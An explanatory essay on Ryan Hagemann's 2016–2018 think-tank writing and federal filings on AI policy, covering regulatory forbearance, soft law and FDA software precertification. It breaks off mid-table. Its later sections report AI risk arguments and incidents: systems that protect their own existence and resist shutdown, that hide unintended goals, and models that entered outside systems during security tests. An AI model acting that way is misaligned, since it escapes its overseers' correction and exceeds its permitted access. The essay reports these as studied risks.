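# Ryan Hagemann's Niskanen Center writing and regulatory filings on artificial intelligence, 2016–2018

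## Who is Ryan Hagemann, and what did he write about AI at the Niskanen Center?

Ryan Hagemann is a technology policy analyst who wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, between 2016 and 2018. This work consists of short posts on the Center's website, formal comments to federal agencies, a newspaper article with one co-author and a long white paper with three. Throughout, he argued for a default he called regulatory restraint, or forbearance, under which agencies should make no rules specific to AI until the prospect of harm is realistic enough to justify them.

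### Career and employer

Hagemann earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at Boston University and a master's in public policy at George Mason University. His early work, for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason, covered the economic and social effects of self-driving cars. At Niskanen, he was first the technology and civil liberties policy analyst, the title given on his Lawfare contributor page and in his 2016 filings. He was director of technology policy by November 2017 and senior director for policy by May 2018.

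He moved to the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group that studies regulation through economics, in May 2019, according to his ICLE staff profile, *Ryan Hagemann*. By January 2020 he had moved to IBM, where Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc (2020) published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* that month as co-directors of the company's Policy Lab. The paper favoured testing systems for bias before deployment. Hagemann was still at IBM in 2024, when his BBB National Programs speaker page, *Ryan Hagemann*, listed him as the company's "Global AI Policy Issue Lead".

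The Niskanen Center is named after the economist William Niskanen. A first-page footer in Hagemann's mid-2016 filings describes the Center as a "libertarian issue advocacy organization" that works by engaging directly in policymaking. The Center's *Conspectus*, an early statement of purpose, describes this work as drafting proposals, building coalitions behind them, and promoting them to legislators and executive officials. Comments to agencies suited this strategy well because they go directly to the people drafting a policy.

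The Niskanen Center did not keep the libertarian label. In the 2019 edition of its *Conspectus*, it described itself as heavily staffed by people who "have come out of the world of libertarianism", and said it favoured interventions that need little micromanagement and don't require the state to know much. The second preference is close to Hagemann's argument that regulators know too little about a young technology to write good rules for it. He seldom argued that companies have a right to be left alone.

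### The 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce

His model for AI policy was a document about online shopping. On July 1, 1997 the Clinton administration issued its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a statement of how governments should treat business on the internet. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to President Clinton, led the work on it. Online trade was still small, and the administration thought it might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. The document sets out five principles:

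1. The private sector should lead, with self-regulation by industry wherever that is appropriate.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, including new taxes and tariffs.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. Governments should recognise what is unusual about the internet, above all its decentralised, bottom-up character.
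5. The legal framework should rest on consistent principles across borders.

There were two main reasons for these. Online businesses have to change quickly to keep up with the technology, so a rule is likely to be out of date by the time a government enacts it, especially if it was written for one technology. Regulators had also spent sixty years building regimes for telephones, radio and television, and there was no reason to assume that these would suit a decentralised network. The administration had a diplomatic motive too. Other countries were already showing signs of imposing taxes, licensing requirements and limits on content, and the administration wanted to prevent this.

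Under the policy's third principle, governments would still protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud and ensure competition. The document also covers nine areas, from customs duties to technical standards, where the administration wanted international agreements.

Hagemann used the Framework in a May 23, 2016 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on internet policy. The agency had asked about the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday objects with sensors and network connections. In *The Benefits, Challenges, and Potential Roles for the Government* (2016), Hagemann copied the first four principles, replaced "the Internet" with "IoT", and recommended the result as federal policy. He left out the fifth, on consistency across borders, and attached the 1997 text as an annex. He reasoned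 that the Internet of Things was the next stage of the same network and raised the same worries about privacy and security, so if the internet had needed no structured regulatory response on privacy, connected devices did not need one either.

The filing also introduces two terms that are central to much of his later writing. Hagemann praised the Clinton administration because it "wisely abstained from imposing ex ante regulations on the Internet". Ex ante means before the event. An ex ante rule might set a design standard or require a company to get approval before it sells a product. Ex post means after the event, when a court or agency imposes liability or a penalty for harm that has occurred. The ex ante rules Hagemann objected to most were precautionary ones, which a government imposes because harm is possible, before anyone has shown harm.

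Hagemann relied on existing legal powers to address harms that did occur. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Hagemann thought this power was broad enough to deal with a device maker that broke its promises to customers. The power is an example of hard law, the statutes and formally adopted regulations that courts and agencies can enforce. Forbearance, as he used the term, therefore meant holding off on new rules while leaving existing ones in force.

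At this stage he was less keen on a softer form of government action, the multistakeholder process, in which industry, government, civil society and academics try to agree on guidance or standards in meetings often convened by an agency. He advised NTIA to avoid these processes wherever it could, writing that they involve too many parties and that the uncertainty makes markets wary. By July 2018 the Niskanen Center (2018) was urging the United States to keep promoting multistakeholder governance of the internet worldwide. The tone had clearly changed, but the two positions are compatible because the earlier one concerns an agency's domestic meetings and the later one concerns international rules for the internet.

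Hagemann wrote that the internet was able to mature "as a result" of Clinton's restraint, but the filing's evidence for this is essentially that one followed the other. The Framework itself slightly weakens his argument. Its first principle acknowledges that government helped finance the internet's early development and says that private companies were already driving its expansion, so some of the growth came before the policy. The Framework's approach still had official support, though. In its own report on the Internet of Things, NTIA reaffirmed the 1997 approach and stated that every later administration had maintained it. A Niskanen Center post quoted that passage with approval, and the Center based its February 2017 follow-up comments to NTIA on the same text.

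### The White House call for comments in 2016

Hagemann's first filing on AI answered a request for information (RFI), a federal agency's public call for comments before it settles a policy. The agency publishes a list of questions and a deadline in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may reply. Unlike formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and has to answer significant objections to it, an RFI involves no draft rule, and the replies are not binding.

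The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science but does not regulate, published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* on June 27, 2016, and accepted comments until July 22. The request listed eleven topics. The first four were the legal and governance implications of AI, its use for public good, its safety and control, and its social and economic implications. Most of the others concerned research and training: the field's fundamental questions and gaps, the education specialists need, support for work across disciplines, useful data sets, and incentive prizes. The last was anything else respondents thought relevant. Replies were voluntary, OSTP could post them online, and it would not consider any over 2,000 words.

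Hagemann filed the 1,862-word *A Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on the last day for submissions. Citing brevity, he addressed only the fourth topic, but his two recommendations also concern governance and safety, the first and third topics. He recommended that officials stop talking about doomsday scenarios and that regulators hold back until harm becomes a realistic prospect.

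Hagemann brought up the 1997 Framework near the end, in a short paragraph and a footnote. He asked OSTP to apply to AI the general approach he had recommended to NTIA two months earlier. He reasoned that AI, data analysis and robotics meet in the Internet of Things, so heavy regulation of any one of them would affect the rest. In the footnote, he conceded that the Framework was written as policy for the commercial internet, but suggested that its theme of "regulatory forbearance and humility" suits AI as well.

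This connection is weaker than the one he drew in May, because connected devices run on the internet and raise many of its old problems. A policy for contracts, tariffs and payments is less obviously relevant to software that steers a car or helps to diagnose a patient, and he does not explain in the comment why the same principles should apply. He carried over the policy's attitude towards new technology but not its detailed provisions.

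OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry, though Hagemann later put the number at "hundreds". Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, announced the publication of the responses that September. The White House's National Science and Technology Council (2016) followed with a report on the future of AI, dated October 12. Hagemann was pleased that the report did not call for bans or approval in advance, and he cited it the next year against people who wanted both.

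### The writings on AI, 2016 to 2018

Hagemann's Niskanen Center writing on AI starts with *The Decentralization, Distribution, and Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, a post of June 6, 2016, seven weeks before the OSTP comment. No filing of his specifically on AI has come to light from 2015 or 2019. In the post, he responded to the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had said at a conference that not all AI futures are benign, by pointing to AI already in daily use, such as Google's search engine and Apple's assistant Siri. These are narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. People feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, which Hagemann thought was a long way off. He drew this contrast in nearly everything he wrote that year.

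In *Why, Robot?* (2016), published on September 7, Hagemann proposed that AI systems should explain their decisions, and doubted that opening up their inner workings would help much. In *2017 Policy Priorities* (2016), addressed to the incoming Congress and administration on November 17, he repeated the two recommendations from the July filing and added some positive ones, including more public money for research on AI's social and economic effects and industry self-regulation as a first step towards standards. He also objected to a clear example of what he called ex ante regulation, the federal road safety agency's idea of approving self-driving cars before sale instead of letting manufacturers certify their own compliance, as they currently do.

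Hagemann wrote two posts in 2017 about public alarm over AI. *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (April 17) discussed a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 American adults, in which 73 percent of Democrats, 74 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of independents wanted US regulation of AI. Hagemann read the result as a passing "techno-panic", though he admitted that it would be useful to know exactly what worried the respondents. *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (July 21) replied to Musk, who had just asked a meeting of state governors for preemptive regulation.

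The posts are brief and take most of their evidence from other sources. For example, all the economic forecasts in the November 2016 post come from one long quotation of the Center for Data Innovation, another Washington think tank. The posts are best read as Hagemann applying views he already held to the week's news.

From late 2017 the subject shifts from whether to regulate AI to who should answer for it. That November, in the Wall Street Journal article *Algorithms With Minds of Their Own*, Levey and Hagemann (2017) argued against "burdensome and unnecessary transparency regulations". Curt Levey was president of the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group. As Hagemann's colleague Stapp (2018) recalled the following May in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, he and Levey instead proposed algorithmic accountability, under which whoever deploys a decision system should answer for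 its results.

In 2018 Hagemann filed comments with agencies whose powers already affected AI, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, and the FTC. On October 23 he wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had asked whether to revise the government's 2016 plan for AI research. That filing, *Request for Information Response* (2018), was his last on AI. Two days later, in a post titled *The Secret Sauce Missing from the National AI Strategy* (2018), he summarised his main request, a review of existing rules that might hinder AI.

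Hagemann's longest work, published at the end of this period, was *The Policymaker's Guide to Emerging Technologies* (2018), a white paper written with Joseph Majkut, Samuel Hammond and Alec Stapp that gathered the Center's technology proposals. It opens with soft law, the guidance and voluntary standards that create expectations without being directly enforceable, then covers antitrust, privacy and copyright, followed by seven technologies from gene therapy to supersonic flight. In the November 13 post that launched it, Hagemann again credited the 1997 Framework with laying the foundation for the internet's rapid spread, and complained that industries dealing in physical things had never had the same treatment.

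The fourth and last part is about AI. The authors call AI a "nexus technology", one whose progress affects many others, an idea Hagemann had used in 2016 to connect AI with the Internet of Things. Here the idea supports something more detailed than a call for restraint. The chapters on online advertising, medical devices and algorithmic accountability each have their own recommendations, and the last also discusses which injuries from an algorithm should count as harm.

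## Why did he oppose regulating AI risk in advance?

Hagemann opposed regulating AI in advance because he thought its dangers were speculative and its benefits had already begun. He made this case most fully in his *Public Interest Comment*, a July 2016 reply to OSTP. He defended it in several posts over the next year as public worry about AI grew.

### The argument in the OSTP filing

Hagemann did not set the argument out formally, but it comes down to three premises:

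1. Nobody can quantify the risk of a runaway, malevolent AI, and such a system may not even be possible.
2. Narrow AI is already doing people good, and much greater benefits are on the way.
3. Alarmed talk from officials leads to badly designed rules, which would delay those benefits or prevent them.

He concluded that regulators should not intervene until a cost-benefit analysis weighing "real harms against real benefits" shows a clear need.

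To support his claim about quantifying risk, Hagemann cited the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Knight used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either from the set-up, as with dice, or from records, as when an insurer counts how many houses burn down each year. "Uncertainty" covers cases with no such basis, often because the event has no precedent. A runaway AI belongs under uncertainty. Hagemann inferred that officials should not talk as if there were a known risk, which is reasonable as a point about language. But he also recommended treating such scenarios with "an air of dismissive skepticism", and Knight's distinction doesn't support that. Knight thought that business people act under uncertainty all the time, and he explained profit as their reward for doing so.

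Hagemann's evidence for AI's present benefits was modest. He pointed to search engines and to the assistants Siri and Cortana. He called other benefits, such as better autism screening and personalised medicine, potentially profound, but described them as only possible. He gave no example of alarmed talk leading to a bad rule. He quoted Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, who urged policymakers to resist a "techno-panic".

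The filing is also unclear about when regulators may act. In the summary, Hagemann would let them intervene once the prospect of harm "becomes realistic enough", but in the conclusion he asks for real harms. With good evidence, a regulator could act before anyone gets hurt under the first standard, but apparently not under the second. Hagemann never chose between them, and much of the case for or against his position depends on which he meant.

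### Jobs and safety research

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) let respondents choose which questions to answer. Hagemann addressed only social and economic implications and skipped a separate topic on safety and control, where an argument about runaway AI would fit better.

Hagemann was more willing to prepare for job losses than for the risk of losing control of AI. In a June post, he had predicted that work would change gradually and that mass displacement would become likely only once machine learning was far more advanced. In the filing, he wrote that AI would certainly eliminate some low-skilled jobs, that mass displacement "may or may not" follow, and that higher productivity would probably create work elsewhere. He recommended unemployment insurance, retraining and other public assistance, and suggested in a footnote that taxes on things like traffic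 congestion could help fund a stronger safety net. He also wanted research on better measures of AI's costs and benefits than GDP per person.

So Hagemann did accept preparing for a harm that nobody could yet measure, at least when this meant public spending rather than rules for developers. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, went further. In a reply collected in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Mallah proposed setting up economic support before jobs disappear. Payments could start at or near zero and rise with need. This is a useful model for other risks too, since the government sets up the system early but spends most of the money only if the harm arrives.

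Hagemann knew some of the literature on AI safety, but he used it mainly as reassurance. He cited a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, to support his statement that the most serious concerns are probably many decades away. He also quoted the Future of Life Institute's call to win the race between technology and wisdom "by supporting AI safety research", but then suggested that government promote consumer education. In its own reply to OSTP, however, MIRI reported wide disagreement about when AI would surpass people, and argued that the technical work should start now because nobody knows when the breakthroughs will come.

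### Fear of AI as a passing phase

In April 2017, Hagemann added an argument about the public's fear of AI. He borrowed the "privacy panic cycle" from Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF, who used it to describe how people react to new technologies that might invade their privacy. The cycle has four stages: trusted beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. Hagemann applied it to AI and, following Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, placed the public in the rising panic stage.

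Hagemann cited the Morning Consult poll as evidence of public dread about AI. Clear majorities across party lines wanted US regulation of AI, and support for international rules was nearly as high, at 69 percent of Democrats, 71 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of independents. In April he thought this dread had yet to peak, but by July he judged that the public was "probably on the cusp of a period of deflating dread".

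The cycle is weak evidence about AI. It describes how fear rises and falls, and people can stop fearing something that is still dangerous. Hagemann's own example, the car, became ordinary under federal safety standards and a regulator that can order recalls. Even so, about one American still dies for every 100 million miles driven, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The history of the car therefore suggests that people can stop fearing a technology while governments regulate it heavily.

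Hagemann also guessed that the people polled were mostly worried about self-driving cars, privacy and jobs rather than the end of the world. He wanted officials to discuss those same practical concerns.

### Does an unmeasured risk count for nothing?

The main weakness in the filing is the step from "nobody can measure this risk" to "regulators should leave it out of account". Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L, and a rule would remove a fraction r of the risk at a cost of C in lost benefits. On a simple cost-benefit test, the rule is worth having if

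r × p × L > C.

If nobody knows p, nobody knows whether this holds. Hagemann in effect assumed that it doesn't, which requires p to be very small. The lack of an estimate is no reason to believe that p is that small. When L is the end of civilisation, even a small p may be enough for it to hold.

Hagemann hinted at a reasonable reply when he wrote that people can often imagine catastrophic consequences of new technologies. If a large enough loss (L) justifies a rule however small its probability (p), then any sufficiently frightening story justifies one, and regulators would have to block nearly every new technology. They need some way to decide which stories to take seriously, and the obvious way is to ask for evidence.

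An explanation of how harm could occur can also be evidence of risk, even without a past disaster. MIRI gave OSTP one, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Designers give a system an objective that depends on some features of the world and leaves out others. A system that pursues the objective very effectively will often push the omitted features to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them. A capable system will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help it finish the task. None of this requires consciousness or malice. In his filing, Hagemann responded to "Terminator-style" fears but did not address this argument, even though he cited MIRI's agenda.

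Hagemann also held forecasts of harm to a stricter standard than forecasts of benefit. In November 2016, he told agencies to consider only "tangible and known costs and benefits, not hypotheticals", a rule that, as worded, applies equally to both. But the same post quotes an estimate that automating knowledge work would generate between $5.2 trillion and $6.77 trillion by 2025, and another that AI could add two percentage points to annual US growth by 2035. Both concerned technology that mostly did not exist yet. An analysis that includes such forecasts should also include forecasts of harm, with both suitably discounted.

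The final problem with waiting for harm is that the first case may be irreversible. Waiting works when people can recover from the first case and learn from it, as they can with most faulty products, but people feared that a runaway AI would do harm nobody could undo. Hagemann's looser trigger for regulation, a realistic prospect of harm, could avoid this problem, but only if someone decides in advance what evidence would make the prospect realistic. He didn't say what that evidence would be.

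### His answer to Elon Musk

Hagemann addressed the case for hedging in his July 2017 reply to Elon Musk, who had told a meeting of state governors that AI was an existential threat. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had asked Musk what regulation he wanted beyond slowing down. Musk said government should first set up an agency to understand the situation, then regulate to protect public safety.

Hagemann acknowledged the argument that governments should hedge against the worst outcomes, especially if civilisation itself might be lost. He essentially answered that Musk had not offered a worthwhile hedge. He argued that the danger was not close, citing the White House forecast that machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence within 20 years. He also argued that strict rules would drive firms to move their research abroad, since capital crosses borders easily and cloud computing means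 AI research isn't tied to a particular place. He asked whether the world would be better off if Musk's own companies, SpaceX and Tesla, had faced a few more regulatory barriers.

The argument about research moving abroad is the best of these, although Hagemann named no firm that had moved its research. It counts against one country acting alone, but not much against international rules, which most people in the Morning Consult poll also supported. The SpaceX example supports his case less well. He asked about "even more stringent" rules for space launches, so launches were evidently regulated already, and SpaceX had prospered anyway.

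Hagemann also spent little time on the first half of Musk's proposal, which was for an agency to study AI. He treated it as a step towards precautionary regulation. Musk may well have intended it as one, but studying AI imposes nothing on developers, and a government could do it without going on to regulate.

### What other respondents told OSTP

The strongest defence of waiting to regulate is that in 2016 nobody knew what a good rule would look like. Some of the people most worried about AI agreed. In a response for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Nick Bostrom called regulation over long-term dangers "extremely premature and undesirable", because current systems were nowhere near powerful enough to pose them. Hagemann later cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as part of the panic over AI. MIRI also advised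 against "broad regulatory interventions".

Bostrom and Mallah disagreed with Hagemann about what to do in the meantime. Bostrom wanted federal money for research on problems such as how to stop a system from resisting attempts to switch it off. Mallah suggested that at least 5 percent of AI funding go to making systems safe, robust and understandable. Neither proposal would have restricted developers, so Hagemann could have supported both without giving up regulatory restraint. By November he favoured more public research money, but for studying AI's economic and social effects.

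Thierer and Castillo (2016), writing for Mercatus in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a fuller argument for restraint than Hagemann did. They defended "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that serious harm will follow. A precautionary rule requires regulators to predict problems, which they often do badly, and it may block the experiments that would have revealed a better solution. AI also has no settled definition, so a rule meant for one application could easily cover another. Thierer and Castillo conceded that some AI might need more regulatory attention if it creates substantial risks to the public. Their argument is better than dismissing the risk, because it relies on the limits of what regulators know and would still hold if the danger were real.

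The Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's sister organisation, was closer to Hagemann in tone. Joshua New, in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, summarised its filing as a warning against "widespread yet unfounded alarmist narratives". He signed the filing with Castro, who had co-written the work on the panic cycle. Hagemann was thus drawing much of his evidence about fear from a small group of like-minded organisations.

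Other respondents wanted government to move sooner. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that government "must act quickly to prepare", since AI would spread fast while standards and skills take time to develop. Manuel Beltran, responding for Boeing, argued that nobody can ever prove that a learning system will not do something wrong. He proposed licensing AI as states license drivers, using tests that estimate how it will behave. He also wanted each system to have a simple, fixed core that nobody could override.

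The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, shared Hagemann's doubts about superintelligence but still asked legislatures to pass "some reasonable statutes", arguing that individual cases make bad law. It recommended regulating step by step, according to the application and the system's autonomy, and asked government to consider limits where machines act too fast for people to supervise. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, instead expected courts to work out much of the right level of regulation case by case. Their disagreement was not about doomsday, so Hagemann's argument against doomsday talk does not settle it.

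### What the White House concluded

The White House report of October 2016 largely supported Hagemann's position on regulation. The National Science and Technology Council reported that respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". Where existing rules covered a risk, the council recommended checking whether they were adequate and adapting them if necessary. It also thought that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

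That last argument differs from Hagemann's. It holds even if the danger is real, and the Council thought prudence called for some attention to it. The Council recommended long-term research and asked a government subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to AGI and report them to senior officials. It also wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. It warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. Hagemann had told regulators to "keep watch", but he proposed no way of doing it. The report pleased both sides, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called it "very promising".

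The Council was less certain about timing than Hagemann's quotation suggests. The cover letter says that human-level machine intelligence was "very unlikely" within 20 years, but the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave it at least an even chance by 2040, only 24 years away. According to a footnote, technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss.

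### The forecasts in 2026

Hagemann's main forecasts were that AGI was not near, that AI would pose no existential challenge for "many, many decades", and that public dread was about to subside. The first was right for several years. It may still be right under the Council's demanding definition of AGI, a machine at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. But his sharp distinction between narrow and general AI has not lasted. His examples in 2016 were programs built for one kind of job, whereas a single model can now translate, write software and do advanced mathematics. Current models clearly meet one of the Council's milestones, a single method that could handle work which had previously needed several.

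Expected dates for AGI have also moved much closer. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said there was a better than even chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg's term may ask for less than the Council's definition, and people who build AI have reasons to be optimistic about its progress. Still, the Council's 20-year period runs until 2036, and "many, many decades" now looks far too confident.

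Specialists who write to OSTP are still worried about AI risk. When the office later asked about national priorities, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues responded with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which called for specific regulation of the most advanced models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, warned in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that systems will "plausibly" acquire unintended goals and hide them. MIRI had opposed broad regulation in 2016, but in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* it asked for restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI.

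There is now direct evidence of AI systems acting outside their intended limits. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models were working on tasks people had set them, so their behavior looks much more like the problem MIRI described in 2016 than like the Terminator.

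These events count against Hagemann's forecasts more than against his rule that regulators should wait for a realistic prospect of harm. The rule can be sound even if he misjudged when that prospect would arrive, and MIRI's own change of position roughly follows it. The incidents even give the rule some support, because they gave warning while people could still respond. On this reading, Hagemann's own test would now allow government to act.

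The stricter version, in which regulators wait for real harm, is harder to defend. *AI as Normal Technology*, a more recent paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for patience on the grounds that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, which would give regulators time to notice small failures before large ones. But slow adoption by customers doesn't prevent accidents during testing, which is when Anthropic's models entered outside systems. Regulators who wait for evidence of harm also need a way to get that evidence when a company would prefer not to publish it.

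## How was soft law supposed to govern AI?

Hagemann expected soft law to do most of the governing while agencies held back from new AI rules. He developed this approach in 2018, first in *New Rules for New Frontiers*, an article in the spring issue of the Washburn Law Journal. *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, which he wrote with Thierer and Thierer's Mercatus Center colleague Jennifer Huddleston Skees, then extended it to a wider range of technologies. The *Policymaker's Guide*, published that November, has the shortest account of the system and applies it to AI.

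### From draft to rule

In the *Guide*, Hagemann and his co-authors took their definition of soft law from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby, and used "soft criteria" for the documents it produces. Their system has three steps:

1. A trade association, university centre, think tank or agency drafts some soft criteria, such as a set of best practices or a technical standard.
2. The draft goes through a multistakeholder process. Drafts that can't win enough agreement there go no further.
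3. Companies adopt the result as a voluntary standard and largely police themselves, or legislators and agencies use it as the basis for hard law. The authors thought the technology industry had mostly taken the voluntary route.

Agencies apply pressure in the background by threatening to regulate, consulting companies, or "jawboning" them (urging them to change without ordering it). They can also offer a sandbox, where a company tests a product under relaxed rules. This pressure gives companies a reason to make concessions, but only if they think the agency might act. That is awkward for Hagemann, because an agency that has publicly committed to forbearance has less to threaten them with.

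Hagemann had also changed his mind about the second step, the meetings. In 2016 he had advised the NTIA against them, but he now thought they gave the whole system its legitimacy.

The *Guide* mentions one set of NTIA meetings that turned out well, on the software bill of materials. This is a list of a program's components that lets users check whether a newly found flaw affects them. One working group was testing the idea with hospitals and device makers. About four years later, in December 2022, Congress required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA such a list, so a voluntary document became hard law.

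The NTIA's meetings on facial recognition went worse. In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out because industry representatives would not agree that companies should get permission before using the technology to identify strangers in the street. With their main opponents gone, the remaining participants agreed on a set of best practices and published it a year later.

For AI generally, the *Guide* recommended that industry develop its own best practices. It also backed the AI in Government Act, a bill to create a policy lab inside the General Services Administration, and suggested that the lab could host multistakeholder meetings on AI. Congress passed a version in 2020, but that law mainly concerns the government's own use of AI.

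### A trend and a recommendation

Hagemann claimed both that soft law was replacing traditional regulation of new technology and that this was a good thing.

The first and more cautious claim appears in *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, an October 2018 Mercatus Center essay in which Hagemann, Skees and Thierer wrote that soft law was becoming dominant "for better or worse". Their two main reasons were that technology changes faster than agencies can write rules, which scholars call the pacing problem, and that Congress had become too dysfunctional to fill the gap. Hagemann also thought that court decisions had helped, above all *Chevron* (1984), which told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so agencies may now find it harder to extend old statutes to new technology. That could make guidance more attractive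 to them but their threats less credible.

The *Guide* recommends soft law most clearly, calling for agencies in health care and manufacturing to adopt it too. In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, Hagemann called it "an ideal compromise" between protecting the public and avoiding burdens on entrepreneurs. The trend toward soft law is poor evidence for that claim, since agencies may use guidance because it is quick and hard to challenge in court, whether or not the public gains.

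### Benefits and costs

*All Roads Lead to Soft Law* (Hagemann, 2018), a June post summarising the Washburn article, lists five benefits of soft law. It lets agencies learn by trial and error. It gives officials something to offer when the public demands action before any harm has occurred, a function Hagemann called a political "steam valve". It is more open and adaptable than ordinary rulemaking, and it builds trust between people who disagree. It also gives supporters of innovation a chance to resist precautionary rules.

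He listed three costs:

- Companies have less long-term legal certainty.
- Industry may capture the process, and the public may lose trust in the institutions involved.
- Opponents of technology can use the process to influence rules.

The last drawback, like the last benefit, is that an informal process is open to whoever turns up and organises well. Hagemann counted this as good or bad depending on which side gained. Legal uncertainty is a more serious problem for his argument, because he usually blamed it on regulators. The *Guide* quotes the co-founder of a nanotechnology drug company, who warned that prolonged ambiguity can make a product impossible to finance. It concedes uncertainty about whether soft law benefits the economy as a whole, but considers the evidence for the technology sector strong.

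In discussing regulatory capture, Hagemann relied on *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. The book argues for giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a place in the negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. Hagemann presented these as advantages of multistakeholder processes, but the NTIA's meetings offered only a place in the negotiations. The groups that left the facial recognition talks had no power to sue or to block the result.

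### Critics from both sides

Free-market critics worried about agency power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*, a reply to an article by Skees, by then writing as Huddleston, asked whether soft law can really be "voluntary and non-coercive". Clyde Wayne Crews, also at the institute, had already called agency guidance "regulatory dark matter", because it can act like a rule without public comment or congressional review. A company that depends on an agency's approval may well treat its suggestions as orders. Hagemann's own account of agency threats supports this objection.

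Other critics think soft law is too weak. Careless companies ignore voluntary codes, so the codes may have the least effect where the danger is greatest. Codes are often too vague for anyone to check whether companies comply, and they can make a neglected problem look as though someone is dealing with it.

In the Mercatus essay, Hagemann and his co-authors accepted that both sides had valid arguments, but replied that Congress was not about to pass anything better. Bills on driverless cars had stalled, for example, and informal guidance was filling the gap. They also expected product recalls and lawsuits to deal with much of the harm. In a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, Marchant similarly defended soft law as one tool among several, useful because people can adopt and revise it quickly.

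This is a good reply when the choice is between a voluntary code and nothing. But a code can also take away the pressure to legislate. Hagemann saw that as one of its benefits, though someone who thinks a statute is needed would object to it.

### Vetting the developer instead of the device

Medical software was the *Guide*'s most detailed case of soft law for AI. The FDA normally reviews medical devices one product at a time, which is slow for software that developers update constantly. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification pilot to test whether it could vet the developer instead. The agency would assess a company on five principles, including product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A company that passed could sell low-risk software without further review and get a shorter review for riskier products. The FDA would monitor how the software performed after release.

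Anastasia Greenberg, a technology policy fellow at Niskanen, and Hagemann welcomed the FDA's plan in *Software Precertification Program (v0.2)* (2018) and made twelve recommendations. Their main complaint was that the FDA had offered no specific standards for AI. They also found the appraisal vague and asked for a scoring sheet, minimum scores and examples of how to measure each item. One of their better ideas was to record how often doctors accept or reject a program's advice and compare this with patient outcomes.

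They attached an eight-item checklist for AI development, illustrated with a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in biopsy images. Developers would:

- check the data for bias and unrepresentative samples
- justify each variable they use
- keep separate data for training, tuning and final testing
- explain how they established the correct answers
- show that cleaning the data didn't distort it
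- look for signs that the model learned too little from its training data, or fitted it too closely
- report accuracy with a suitable measure
- plan updates based on use in practice

This advice is sensible, and most of it is still standard practice. In one less careful example, the developers keep only images on which three radiologists agree completely. This removes the hardest cases, so the program would probably score better in testing than in a clinic.

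### The risk formula

Greenberg and Hagemann also wanted to replace the FDA's method of sorting software by risk. The agency used an international grid that combines the seriousness of a condition with the role the software plays in treating it. They objected, reasonably, that a melanoma program could fit several boxes. They proposed a single score:

risk = (severity + proportion of users with the condition + error rate) / 3

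Each term runs from 0 to 1, and severity refers to the most serious condition the software could detect. They suggested rating scores from 0 to 0.3 as low risk, 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate and 0.5 to 1 as high, which puts a score of exactly 0.5 in two categories. Precertified companies would need FDA review before sale only for high-risk software.

The first row below is their own example. The others show how the formula behaves with different numbers.

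| Software | Severity | Proportion | Error rate | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma program | 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.05 | 0.26 | Low |
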